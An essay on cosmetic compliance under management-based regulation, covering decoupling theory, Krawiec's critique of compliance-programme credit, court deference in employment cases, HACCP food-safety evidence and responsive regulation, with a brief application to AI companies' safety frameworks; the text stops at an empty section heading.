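# Cosmetic compliance when regulators can check only processes and paperwork

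## What it means to check paperwork instead of risk

Cosmetic compliance is the adoption of policies, committees, audits and plans that satisfy a regulator without reducing the conduct or risk the law targets. It can arise wherever an agency can observe a firm's safety arrangements more easily than how safe the firm is. Scholars have studied it in corporate crime, pollution control and the safety of hazardous plants. The question of whether compliance is cosmetic now also applies to the documents in which AI companies describe how they will handle dangerous models.

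A compliance structure is any visible arrangement meant to ensure that a firm obeys the law, such as a code of conduct, a training course, a hotline or an internal audit. Many firms combine several of these into one system. *Compliance Management Systems* (2021), a research review, describes such systems as checklist-like processes that managers use to identify the firm's legal duties, assign someone to each, track progress and correct lapses. An environmental management system is a firm's set of procedures for identifying and managing its environmental effects, and ISO 14001 is the main standard that outside auditors use to certify these systems. Self-policing means that a firm looks for and reports its own violations, usually in return for lower penalties.

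### Three kinds of rule

To reduce the danger of fire in an office building, a city can order the owner to install sprinklers on every floor and doors of a certain width. It can instead require that everyone be able to leave the building within four minutes, and let the owner work out how. Or it can require the owner to study how a fire might start and spread in that particular building, write a plan for preventing and escaping one, train the staff and revise the plan every year.

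Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classify such rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government intervenes. The sprinkler order is technology-based regulation, which governs how the firm acts. The four-minute limit is performance-based regulation, which governs the result. The order to study the building and write a plan is management-based regulation, which requires the firm to analyse its own risks and write a plan, and usually to follow it. The government fixes neither the plan's content nor the result. The criteria for the plan are general, and typically require it to cover the hazards, the measures against them, the monitoring and correction of problems, training, and a way of evaluating the whole plan.

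The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017), an article on a US National Academies report of the same name, notes that rules requiring management systems are sometimes called "performance-based", although they set no level of performance. In a presentation on regulatory design, Coglianese gives an example of a rule that does set one, a time limit for leaving a building. The presentation also includes the general duty, such as an order to keep a workplace free from recognised hazards. A general duty names the outcome that matters, but a regulator may learn of a breach only after an accident.

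The National Academies observe that regulators tend to combine required management systems with rules about particular sources of risk, and that the combination depends on the regulator's ability to audit and inspect.

### Why regulators settle for the plan

Coglianese and Lazer say the choice of regulation depends on two conditions. If the government can cheaply measure the result it wants, or a close proxy, it can require firms to achieve that result. If firms are alike and their technology is stable, it can find out which equipment works and require every firm to install it. The case for requiring firms to have a plan is strongest when neither condition holds.

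Meat inspection is one example. US inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued rules requiring each meat and poultry firm to trace hazards through its production line, pick the points where it can control them, set its own limit for each point and record whether it stays within that limit. Inspectors review the firm's plan and records, and may still take their own samples.

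The risk of rare disasters is even harder to measure. The National Academies point out that it is inherently difficult to evaluate a safety rule meant mainly to prevent very rare catastrophes. Suppose a chemical plant has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exploding in any year, and a good safety programme would halve it. Over ten years, the plant has about a 99.0% chance of no explosion without the programme and about 99.5% with it, so a clean record is weak evidence that a plant is safe. Even across a hundred such plants, a regulator would expect only one explosion in those ten years without the programme and half of one with it. Delayed harms cause a similar problem. If a solvent causes cancer twenty years after exposure, this year's cases reflect the working practices of two decades ago.

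AI is also hard to regulate because its uses vary. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) accept that an AI-assisted braking system in a car can face the same performance test as any other brakes. But a general-purpose language model has many uses, and they keep changing, so neither a fixed design nor a uniform test suits it well. Coglianese and Crum conclude that governments should regulate AI mainly by requiring firms to manage it, with people inside each firm monitoring it continuously.

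Planning requirements are attractive because a firm knows its own hazards better than any inspector does. But Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that the firm may have no motive to spend money on risks that fall on other people, or to reveal what it knows. They hold that required planning can still change what firms do under the right conditions, whereas the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec argues that rewarding visible compliance structures produces window-dressing.

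### From document to risk

A document reduces harm only if three things happen. It has to lead the firm to carry out routines such as readings, meetings and training. Those routines have to change how people do the hazardous work. And that change has to affect whatever causes the harm. Any of these steps can fail, and a regulator who reads only the document won't see the failure.

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, the organisational sociologists Bromley and Powell (2012) name two ways paperwork can fail to reduce risk. In a policy-practice gap, the firm does not do what its documents say. In a means-ends gap, the firm follows its documents, but doing so does not reduce the risk.

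A hypothetical furniture factory sprays varnish that gives off solvent vapour, which can explode. The law requires the factory to have a plan for preventing explosions. Under the plan, a worker measures the vapour with a meter at the start of every shift, writes the reading in a log, and stops the spraying if the reading exceeds a limit. Everyone in the spray shop also takes a yearly course on handling solvents.

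Suppose the one worker who knew how to use the meter has left, and nobody has taken readings since spring. This is a policy-practice gap, because the plan in the binder is still good but nobody is following it.

Suppose instead that a worker takes the reading every shift and the log is complete and true. The plan puts the meter at head height, next to a fan, but the vapour is heavier than air and collects in a pit under the spraying line, beside a motor that sparks. Every reading is low. This is a means-ends gap: the factory follows its plan but is as likely to explode as it was before it had one. The yearly course can leave the same kind of gap by failing to change what workers do. Everyone attends and passes the quiz, but the sprayers still leave solvent drums open because closing them takes time and the factory pays by the finished piece.

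An inspector who visits unannounced and asks to see the meter will discover the missing readings. But no factory record mentions the pit, and finding it takes someone who understands how the vapour moves and measures somewhere the plan leaves out.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of both gaps comes from Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They wanted to explain why organisations build so much formal structure when researchers kept finding that daily work didn't follow it. Part of their answer was legitimacy. A company with safety rules, a safety department and a safety programme looks responsible to courts, insurers and the state, whether or not these make anyone safer. One of their examples is No Smoking signs, which a building needs in order to avoid a charge of negligence, even if nobody enforces them.

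Because close inspection would expose the mismatch, organisations of this kind keep their structure separate from their work, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling, and they minimise inspection. Outsiders, including accrediting bodies and government agencies, cooperate by taking credentials at face value, because that is a more stable arrangement than checking. Meyer and Rowan expected this mainly in organisations whose output is hard to appraise, such as schools and research units. Hard-to-measure output also leads regulators to require plans, so the plans tend to appear in the same settings where Meyer and Rowan would expect structure to diverge from work. Their article is a theory with illustrations, though, and they took no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall.

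In one passage they remarked that "decisions are often unimplemented, or if implemented have uncertain consequences". Later researchers mostly studied the unimplemented decisions. Bromley and Powell examined the uncertain consequences, or means-ends gap, and argued that this had become the more common and more serious problem because growing demands for accountability press organisations to align their practices with their policies. They associated the gap with increasingly complex internal structures, perpetual reform, and resources that drift away from core goals. They based this judgement on a review of existing research and did not count how often each problem occurs.

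Auditing is a good example, which *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) takes from the accounting scholar Michael Power. Organisations set up audit committees, appoint audit officers and carry out audits, but the audits stay only loosely connected to the organisation's core goals. In regulation, the goals that matter are the law's rather than the organisation's, and a structure may serve the firm very well, for instance by protecting it from penalties, while doing nothing for the public.

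### Why one gap is harder to close

Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues (2024), in *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling*, cite the food company Nestlé as a case of a means-ends gap. Nestlé made substantive efforts to set up a system for detecting and remedying child labour among its cocoa suppliers, including local training, but many years later the system had not substantially reduced child labour on the farms. Following Bromley and Powell, they write that more monitoring and transparency can narrow a policy-practice gap, but that a means-ends gap is much harder to restrain.

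Closing the gap between rules and practice may even widen the gap between practice and results. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, makes this argument about voluntary sustainability standards, such as labels for timber or fish. Where outsiders cannot easily observe what firms do or what results from it, the people who write a standard make its rules concrete and uniform so they can catch firms that only pretend to comply. Uniform rules then fit badly where causes are complex and sites differ. In the furniture trade, a national rule that every spray shop hang its meter at head height and keep a standard log would stop factories from keeping meters in drawers, but it would also leave the pit unmonitored in every factory that has one.

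Wijen's argument is conceptual, but a study of four multinationals by Athanasopoulou and colleagues, based on 81 interviews and published documents, offers some support for it. Two of the companies adapted their social responsibility programmes to what they learned was happening at particular sites. These programmes came closer to their goals than those of the two companies that standardised. The sample is small, and the researchers judged success by what managers and intended beneficiaries perceived. They also note that outsiders find the adaptive, experimental approach harder to evaluate, which is awkward for any regulator.

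### What counts as cosmetic

Cosmetic compliance does not require lying. If the furniture factory's foreman invents the meter readings, he commits fraud, which is a familiar kind of case for a regulator who can prove it. But if he logs true readings taken in the wrong place, the log contains no false statements. Meyer and Rowan described the confidence that people inside such organisations show in their structures as "in no way fraudulent", since staff may sincerely believe in the procedures and work hard to keep things running around them.

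Honest failure is harder to distinguish from cosmetic compliance. The factory's engineers may have put the meter at head height because they thought the vapour collected there, and they may move it as soon as someone tests the pit. Compliance becomes cosmetic if the foreman reports vapour in the pit and the managers leave the meter where it is because the inspector accepts the log. The two factories look identical on the first day, but they respond differently to evidence that the measure does not work.

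A sound plan that nobody uses is a different failure, because following it would reduce the risk. A plan may go unused because the firm lacks staff or money, and sometimes the law allows this. As Coglianese and Lazer describe it, the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to analyse that use, write a plan for reducing it and have a state-authorised planner certify the plan. It does not require them to carry out the plan. A firm that shelves a good plan has therefore complied, and the plan is cosmetic only if the firm presents it to others as its actual practice.

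We cannot infer anyone's motive from a gap between policy and practice. In *Faking it or muddling through*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinationals, and found that firms under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When parts of a firm responded without coordinating with each other, the gap could be deliberate or unplanned.

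Validation means testing whether a compliance structure changes conduct, not just whether it exists. In the spray shop, that would mean watching on an ordinary day to see whether the sprayers close the drums. Comparing factories that have a structure with factories that lack one is a weaker test because of selection effects, meaning that the two groups differed before adoption. Careful owners may be more likely to seek certification, and their factories would have been safer even without it.

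### The documents of AI companies

A safety case is a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An AI safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it will then apply. California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice both call for this kind of document. A company publishes a system card with a particular model to report what the model can do, how the company tested it and which safeguards it applied. Comparing a company's framework with its system cards can reveal a policy-practice gap, where the company doesn't do what its policy says. Even if the two matched perfectly, there could still be a means-ends gap, where following the policy doesn't make the model safe.

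## The case that rewarding visible structures produces window-dressing

Since 1991, a company convicted of a US federal crime has been able to get a smaller fine if it had an effective compliance programme when the crime took place. Courts and agencies have since offered similar leniency in other fields, from pollution to workplace harassment. Sceptics argue that this gives firms a reason to buy whatever a court will recognise as a programme, whether or not it stops anyone from breaking the law.

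Krawiec made this argument at length in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). She uses "negotiated governance" to mean regulation in which firms help work out what the law requires and how it is enforced. Its supporters expect cooperation to produce better rules than orders from above, because outsiders don't know enough about each workplace. Krawiec agrees that much American law develops through such bargaining, but she thinks the supporters overlook how much firms and their advisers stand to gain from it.

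### The discount at sentencing

The sentencing discount grew out of a scandal in the mid-1980s, when a whistleblower exposed fraud, overbilling and kickbacks among defence contractors. Fifty-five contractors agreed to adopt ethics codes and appoint ethics officers, largely to fend off federal regulators. The US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines federal judges use, then began work on rules for sentencing organisations. According to Krawiec, its early drafts gave no credit for compliance programmes. The commission considered basing fines on the organisation's culpability, or on the harm done and the chance of detection, and found both schemes unworkable. After hard lobbying by business groups, it adopted a system that closely resembled the contractors' agreement.

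Under these guidelines, a judge sets a base fine and multiplies it by a number between 0.05 and 4 that depends on the firm's culpability score. The score rises if senior people took part in the crime and falls if the firm reported itself or cooperated. An effective compliance programme lowers the score by three points. Krawiec says this can cut the fine by up to 60% if there are no aggravating factors.

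Soltes (2018), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corporate Compliance Programs*, mentions fine reductions of as much as 95%. That matches the lowest multiplier, which a firm could reach only if it also earned other credits. Soltes also cites an example from the legal scholar Frank Bowman, in which employees of a firm with more than 5,000 staff cause a $10 million loss. An effective programme lowers the firm's fine range from $20–40 million to $4–8 million.

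Judges almost never grant this credit. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2022), only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced since fiscal year 1992 received it, and 89.6% had no compliance programme. The Commission suggests that lacking a programme may contribute to prosecution. One could also conclude that a discount this rare can't distort much.

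Krawiec, who counted two reductions between 1994 and 2001, has a different explanation. Most convicted organisations are small. They often can't afford a programme, and they would be ineligible for the credit anyway because their senior managers took part in the crime. Laufer (1999), in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance*, likewise reports that small private businesses account for more than 95% of corporate convictions each year. Large firms usually negotiate a civil settlement or a plea agreement, and Krawiec says their programmes influence those negotiations. Soltes notes that the Justice Department has also told prosecutors, in memos, to consider a firm's programme when deciding whether to charge it.

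The Commission's figures therefore exclude much of the reward. They also don't show whether a firm's programme prevented a crime or led a prosecutor not to bring charges, because in either case the firm never reaches sentencing.

A programme can count as effective even if it failed to stop the crime in question, since otherwise no convicted firm could earn the credit. The judge therefore has to look at the programme's parts, which in Krawiec's summary of the guidelines are a written code, training, monitoring and auditing, a way to report violations without reprisal, and a senior person in charge. A firm can set up all of these while still paying and promoting people for results they can reach only by breaking the law.

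The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Effective Compliance and Ethics Programs in Chapter Eight* (2004) strengthened the criteria a year after Krawiec's article, but the Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) still includes the credit.

### When a written policy was enough

Employment law offers clearer examples of courts accepting a structure at face value. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and courts treat harassment as a form of discrimination. In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, both decided in 1998, the Supreme Court gave employers a defence when a supervisor's harassment had created a hostile environment without the employer's knowledge. The employer must show that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly, and that the employee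 unreasonably failed to use the remedies it provided. The defence does not apply if the supervisor took tangible action against the employee, such as firing or demoting them.

A year later, in *Kolstad v. American Dental Association*, the Court held that an employer could avoid punitive damages for discrimination by its managers if it had made good-faith efforts to comply with Title VII.

The Supreme Court never said that a written policy was enough to protect an employer from liability for harassment, but some lower courts came close. In *Idusuyi v. State of Tennessee* (2002), a federal appeals court ruled for the employer because it had a policy against sexual harassment, a complaint procedure the plaintiff had not used, and a two-hour training session. In *Madray v. Publix Supermarkets* (2000), the plaintiff had complained informally to three managers. The court held that the employer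 still didn't know about the harassment because the plaintiff had not used the complaint channels specified in its policy, even though those channels were meant to bring harassment to the employer's attention.

In *Molnar v. Booth* (2000), an appeals court held that an employer with no policy aimed specifically at sexual harassment could never show reasonable care. Krawiec concludes that many lower courts seemed to treat these structures as necessary and sufficient for avoiding liability. But she chose the cases to illustrate the point, and she acknowledges that many courts found employers' procedures too weak to prove good faith under *Kolstad*.

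### How firms fill the gaps in the law

Krawiec explains how courts came to accept these structures by comparing a law to an incomplete contract. The parties to a contract cannot foresee everything, and writing down everything they can foresee would cost too much. Some things that matter, such as how hard a partner works, may be obvious to both sides but impossible to prove in court. When the parties find a gap, they renegotiate, and each tries to take more of the gains. Legislators have the same limits, and sometimes they leave a law vague on purpose. Title VII, for instance, forbids discrimination without defining it or specifying how an employer can show that it has not discriminated.

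Krawiec divides the bargaining into four phases, though she says they overlap in practice. It starts when a legislature passes an incomplete law.

In the second phase, firms learn what the law supposedly requires. Executives rarely read statutes, so they rely on lawyers, consultants and personnel staff, whom Krawiec calls legal compliance professionals. These advisers gain if the legal risk sounds serious and the remedy is something they supply, such as a manual or a training course. They need not be cynical, since people tend to interpret ambiguous information in ways that suit them. Managers want to satisfy the courts with as little disruption as possible. A diversity course suits both groups better than a rule that would limit whom managers can hire and fire.

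In the third phase, one interpretation spreads through journals, workshops and memos to clients until most firms have adopted it. In the fourth, a court or agency has to decide whether the interpretation is right. Courts and agencies are short of time and expertise, so they often compare the firm with the rest of its industry. Their approval makes the practice even more common, and any firm that hasn't adopted it looks careless.

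Krawiec's main example is the internal grievance procedure, a channel for employees to complain about discrimination. She draws on a study by the sociologists Lauren Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger, who reviewed articles on these procedures in personnel, management and legal journals from 1964 to 1989. The articles told employers that a grievance procedure would keep complaints out of court and that judges would reward them for having one.

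Employers kept adopting the procedures, although neither claim had much basis at the time. The procedures had almost no effect on the number of outside complaints. Before 1986, employers raised the grievance-procedure defence in only thirteen discrimination cases, and only six of those courts showed any willingness to consider it.

In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the Supreme Court suggested that a better procedure might have helped protect the bank. Edelman and her co-authors found 116 later cases in which the defence came up. In 91% of them the court indicated that a well-structured procedure could protect the employer, and in 36% it did. *Faragher* made the defence official in 1998, so legal advice that had been bad when employers began following it years earlier was now good.

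This history shows that firms adopted the procedures before the law rewarded them, but, as Krawiec says, it doesn't show that the procedures were useless. Researchers can count complaints but not acts of discrimination, and internal complaints rose where firms had grievance procedures, probably because employees felt safer complaining.

### Less deterrence, more spending

Krawiec expects two kinds of harm from this system, the first being that it deters too little misconduct. The signs of an effective programme are easy to copy, and after a violation a court can't easily tell whether the programme was real. A firm that profits from breaking the law can therefore lower its liability without changing its behaviour, and so can managers who collect the gains from misconduct while the shareholders bear most of the losses.

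The second is wasted money. Even a firm with honest managers and sensible incentives will eventually employ someone who breaks the law. If it has fewer visible structures than its competitors when that happens, it risks a harsher penalty, so it buys structures it doesn't need. Some people in the compliance business called the 1991 guidelines "The Ethics Consultants Full Employment Act". By 2018, according to Soltes, the average multinational was spending more than $3.5 million a year on its compliance programme.

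Krawiec limits her claim in several ways. She does not think compliance structures are inherently bad, and she believes most managers sincerely want to prevent violations. She does not say that all negotiated governance must fail, since other forms, such as industry-set standards, may work better. She built her theory mainly on employment law, where judges filled many gaps, and she accepts that other fields may have developed differently. She also allows that some judges may accept symbolic compliance because they dislike discrimination suits.

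Krawiec's argument depends on the structures having little effect on conduct, which is how she reads the studies available in 2003. In a follow-up article, *Organizational Misconduct*, she argues more firmly that any system that bases liability on internal compliance structures is likely to fail, because courts and agencies know too little about whether the structures work. Part of this claim can be checked against court opinions, which record whether judges asked if the structures worked.

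### Judges who took the structure as proof

Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity holds that a law gets part of its meaning from the organisations it regulates. Employers respond to a vague law by creating policies and offices, which become so familiar that lawyers, employees and eventually judges equate them with compliance. Unlike Krawiec's account, Edelman's doesn't require anyone to act opportunistically. Most federal judges have held leadership posts in organisations and represented large ones as lawyers, so an employer with a formal discipline procedure may look fair to them.

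*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same data to study who won. The researchers took every fiftieth opinion from chronological lists of district and appeals court opinions. Law students with at least 100 hours of training recorded how judges treated 45 types of structure, from antidiscrimination policies to layoff plans.

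The researchers counted an opinion as deferential if the judge treated a structure as a sign of nondiscrimination without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it was inadequate. In *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984), the appeals court faulted a dismissed employee for not using the grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him it would be useless. The court also accepted the hospital's claim that it was reducing its workforce, even though he was the only person who lost his job.

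In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), a starker example that Krieger and colleagues also cite, the employer's policy required the plaintiff to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser, and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged these flaws but ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

Edelman and colleagues did not count a judge as deferring to a structure if the judge examined it even briefly, whatever the judge concluded. By this narrow definition, deference appeared in 20% to 30% of district court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts it rose from none before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. The researchers found deference most likely when plaintiffs lacked clout and, as Meyer and Rowan's theory would suggest, when judges had to rule on something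 they couldn't observe, such as an employer's intent.

Employees won at least something in 43% of all the cases, but were less likely to win when judges deferred to the employer's structures. Krieger and colleagues estimated how the odds changed with each structure a judge deferred to, after adjusting for the plaintiff's characteristics, the type of court, the legal claims and the year. Their coefficients imply that an employee with an even chance of winning something would drop to about 25% if the judge deferred to one structure, and to about 23% if the judge instead examined the structure and found it adequate. An unexamined structure thus helped the employer nearly as much as one the judge had examined and approved, and judges deferred to almost twice as many structures as they examined and approved.

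These figures don't prove that deference caused the defeats, because a judge who has already decided for the employer may mention its policies to justify the ruling. Krieger and colleagues concede this, but point out that the pattern held when they compared opinions by the same judge, and was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It also held in rulings on employers' requests for judgment without a trial, where judges may not draw inferences against the employee.

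Hostility to plaintiffs therefore doesn't explain the pattern well. Weak cases might explain it, since a judge who sees little evidence of discrimination has less reason to probe the employer's policies. The researchers also did not measure whether judges assessed the structures correctly. Their data are good evidence that federal judges often credited structures without testing them, but they don't show how many of those structures were hollow.

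### Compliance as insurance

Laufer is more concerned with what happens inside the firm once a programme protects it. Under American law, a company can be criminally liable for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work, a rule known as vicarious liability. Laufer describes how firms spent much of the twentieth century trying to shift that risk onto their employees.

The sentencing guidelines gave firms a new way to shift blame onto junior staff. A firm's culpability score and the credit for its compliance programme both depend on whether top managers were involved, so the firm benefits if only junior staff are blamed. The programme helps it present the offender as a "wayward" employee who ignored the rules. Its lawyers may also help prosecutors convict that employee, which helps the firm get leniency.

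Laufer regards compliance as a form of insurance. A firm that buys just enough compliance to shift liability away from itself then has less reason to be careful. Economists call this moral hazard, as when a driver takes more risks because an insurer will pay for the damage. Under Laufer's argument, a compliance programme could do some good and still leave the firm less careful overall, because protection from liability weakens its motive to prevent crime in other ways. Laufer describes the evidence on whether programmes work as equivocal, and the argument does not establish how many firms act on this incentive.

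### A worked example

A hypothetical firm can earn 12 from misconduct. It has a 20% chance of being caught, and the fine is 100. The expected fine is 20, so the misconduct loses 8 on average and the firm is better off obeying the law.

Now suppose a cosmetic programme costs 2 and cuts the fine to 40, a 60% reduction, as in Krawiec's account of the guidelines. The programme neither prevents nor reveals misconduct.

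| | Gain from misconduct | Expected fine | Cost of programme | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 12 | 20 | 0 | −8 |
| Cosmetic programme, regulator accepts it | 12 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Cosmetic programme, regulator always sees through it | 12 | 20 | 2 | −10 |

The discount has made misconduct profitable. If the regulator has a probability q of recognising that the programme is cosmetic and restoring the full fine, the expected fine is 0.2 × (40 + 60q), or 8 + 12q. The firm's net gain is then 2 − 12q, so it loses money once q exceeds one sixth.

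One in six is a low threshold, but it rises with the gain from misconduct. If the misconduct earned 17, the full fine would still deter it, but the regulator would have to detect more than seven in twelve cosmetic programmes.

The same numbers show why honest firms overspend. Suppose a large firm knows that an employee will break the law against its wishes, and the chance of being caught and the fine are the same as before. The cosmetic programme reduces the firm's expected fine by 12, so the firm gains by buying it at any price below 12, even though the programme prevents nothing.

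The example assumes that the programme has no effect on the chance of being caught. If even a half-hearted hotline raised that chance from 20% to 30%, the expected fine would be 12 with the discount, and the firm would lose 2 on average from the misconduct. The example also assumes that the firm knows the odds and cares only about its average profit.

Above all, it assumes that someone discovers the harm and that the firm can pay. Misconduct would earn 2 on average if the chance of being caught were 10%, even at the full fine, or if the chance stayed at 20% but the firm had only 50 to pay with. In both cases, even a regulator who could spot every cosmetic programme would fail to deter the firm. Both problems are likely where harm is rare or delayed. Nobody may trace a slow-acting harm to the firm, and a company whose plant has just exploded may not be able to pay for the damage.

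## The case that required planning can change what firms do

If fines deter too little where harm is rare or slow to appear, a government can order every firm to study its hazards before anyone gets hurt. Defenders of this approach think the study itself can change how a firm behaves. Managers may never have looked for hazards because looking costs money and seldom turns up anything profitable. Once they are required to look, they may find improvements they want to make anyway, and the regulator can press them to make the rest.

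Even firms in a narrow industry can differ too much for one set of instructions to suit them all. Coglianese and Lazer cite the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which observed that no two juice processors use the same ingredients, technique and building, even when they make similar products. When firms write their own plans, managers may also follow the rules more willingly than they would follow rules from outside, and they are free to try cheaper methods.

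### When a firm will plan, and when it will act on the plan

Coglianese and Lazer model the firm's choice in two stages. The firm first decides whether to plan, at a cost C, and then whether to act on the plan. Planning reveals M, the amount the firm itself would gain or lose by acting on the plan. Before planning, the firm knows only the expected value, E(M). The government can penalise a firm for having no plan, for not acting on it, or for both.

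| Does planning look worthwhile in advance (E(M) greater than C)? | Does acting on the plan pay (M greater than 0)? | What the government has to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Acting on the plan |
| No | No | Both |

The Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires firms to plan but not to act. It is based on the assumption that firms won't plan unprompted but will profit from acting on what they find. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. That is encouraging, but the results were self-reported, and a single small project was enough to count. Coglianese and Lazer think that, more often, firms don't profit from either planning or acting. They give the example of food safety, because it is hard to trace an illness back to one plant.

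Enforcing only the action can discourage planning. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a change that saves it $1 million. Planning is then worth $100,000 on average, so the firm will plan if doing so costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that planning will reveal a change that helps only the public, which the regulator would force the firm to make at a cost of $2 million. Planning now loses the firm $100,000 on average, before counting the cost of the planning itself. If that cost is $50,000, the firm will plan only if the expected penalty for having no plan exceeds $150,000.

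Even then, the firm can save money by writing a plan that omits the $2 million problem. Coglianese and Lazer recognize this difficulty. The hazards that an inspector would overlook are the easiest for a firm to leave out, so the regulator has to judge the quality of the analysis as well as check that a plan exists.

### Food safety

The 1996 rules for meat and poultry plants let each firm set its own safety limits, using a method called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). A firm that cooks chicken might set a minimum oven temperature. If a batch falls outside the limit, the firm has to find and remove the cause and keep contaminated food off the market. The US Department of Agriculture doesn't approve each firm's plan in advance, but it can penalise the firm later if the plan is inadequate.

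Contamination fell after the rules took effect. The department found Salmonella about 10% to 60% less often in poultry, beef, pork and turkey, depending on the product. Illnesses from the seven main bacteria that federal health officials track fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer warn that these before-and-after figures don't control for other causes. The department had set limits for Salmonella and E. coli alongside the planning requirement, and those limits may have caused some of the decline.

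A study of fruit juice has a better design. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, used illness data from 1998 to 2008 and a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in a group covered by a rule with the change over the same period in a group not covered. They estimated that the juice rule prevented 462 to 508 illnesses a year. But the rule required more than planning. According to an industry statement published by Just Food, processors also had to cut the most resistant pathogens 100,000-fold, which in practice means pasteurising the juice or doing something equivalent.

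Evidence from other fields is weaker still. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but that period began five years before the federal workplace safety agency adopted its planning rule for chemical plants in 1992. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) followed in 1996. In Massachusetts, which has a planning law, firms cut their use of toxic chemicals by 41% in the 1990s. The state's toxic emissions fell even faster, but emissions also fell by more than the national average in several nearby states without a planning law.

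Inspections of HACCP plans went badly. The FDA could visit fish processors only once a year, and about half the time the product line it had chosen wasn't running, so the inspector read only the paperwork. Three years into the programme, most fish processors still had plans that didn't comply with the rule. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth, it found significant violations in 44 of them, and in 42 of those the hazard analysis was incomplete.

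The figure can't be applied to the whole industry unless the department picked those plants at random. A firm that avoids finding expensive problems would be likely to produce an incomplete analysis, but so would a small plant with no microbiologist. The fall in contamination is harder to explain, given that so many plans were defective. Either a flawed plan still does some good, or something other than the plans caused the fall. Coglianese and Lazer lean towards the first explanation, but their data can't rule out the second.

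### Enforcement that escalates

Required planning needs a regulator who can make firms take it seriously. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that regulators start gently and escalate. They drew this as a pyramid, and a blog post on their work, *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020), describes its levels. At the base, the regulator explains the rule and tries to persuade the firm to comply. If that fails, the regulator sends warning letters or imposes civil penalties. At the top, it can seek criminal penalties or revoke the firm's licence.

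The severe measures at the top are supposed to make the gentle ones work. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (Braithwaite, 2014) explains that a tough final sanction creates so much pressure to settle problems lower down that regulators rarely have to use it. This suits required planning, because a firm that expects help at first has less reason to hide what it finds. If a furniture factory tells the inspector that solvent vapour is collecting in a pit, the inspector can help it move the meter and fine it only if the managers refuse.

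Braithwaite concedes in *Responsive regulation and developing economics* (2005) that the approach needs "a big stick at the peak", which is expensive and requires a capable state. Firms also have to know about the penalties. Coglianese, in *Building Better Compliance*, a response to a study of corporate crime, describes a survey in which only about 40% of managers had heard of an environmental enforcement case in their own state and industry. The managers who knew most about enforcement were no more likely than others to report improving their compliance.

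Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to give public interest groups regulatory powers so that industry could not capture the regulator. *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of their book, objects that they underestimated the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence.

Cosmetic compliance is a more basic problem because it looks like cooperation. A regulator escalates when it sees a firm resisting. If the firm submits a tidy plan and answers every letter, the regulator may never move beyond persuasion.

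### Solutions built inside the firm

Some defenders rely less on the regulator's penalties than on the firm's ability to solve its own problems. In *Second Generation Employment Discrimination* (2001), the legal scholar Susan Sturm examined biases that are hard to define in a rule, such as a habit of giving men the best assignments. She proposed that employers look for these patterns and correct them, with encouragement from courts, employees, lawyers and outside organisations.

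One of her three case studies is the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche, which had hired many women for years but made few of them partners. Its leaders assumed that women were leaving to raise children. When the firm investigated, it found that most of the women who had left were working elsewhere, and that men had been getting better assignments and more mentoring. The firm began reviewing how each office assigned work, and the gap between men's and women's departure rates narrowed.

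Michael Dorf, a legal scholar whom Krawiec also counts among the supporters of negotiated governance, has a more general version of the idea. A central body sets a broad goal and lets local bodies pursue it in their own ways. The local bodies report their results, and the central body raises the standard as it learns which methods work best.

This is a good answer to courts that accept a written policy at face value. A judge who followed Sturm would ask what the employer had discovered about its own workplace and what it had done in response. But Sturm chose her cases to illustrate the elements of a successful approach, so they don't show how many employers would make the same effort. Dorf's method also needs results to compare, such as the promotions an employer can count every year. Explosions at chemical plants are too rare for this.

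### How a structure built for show could become real

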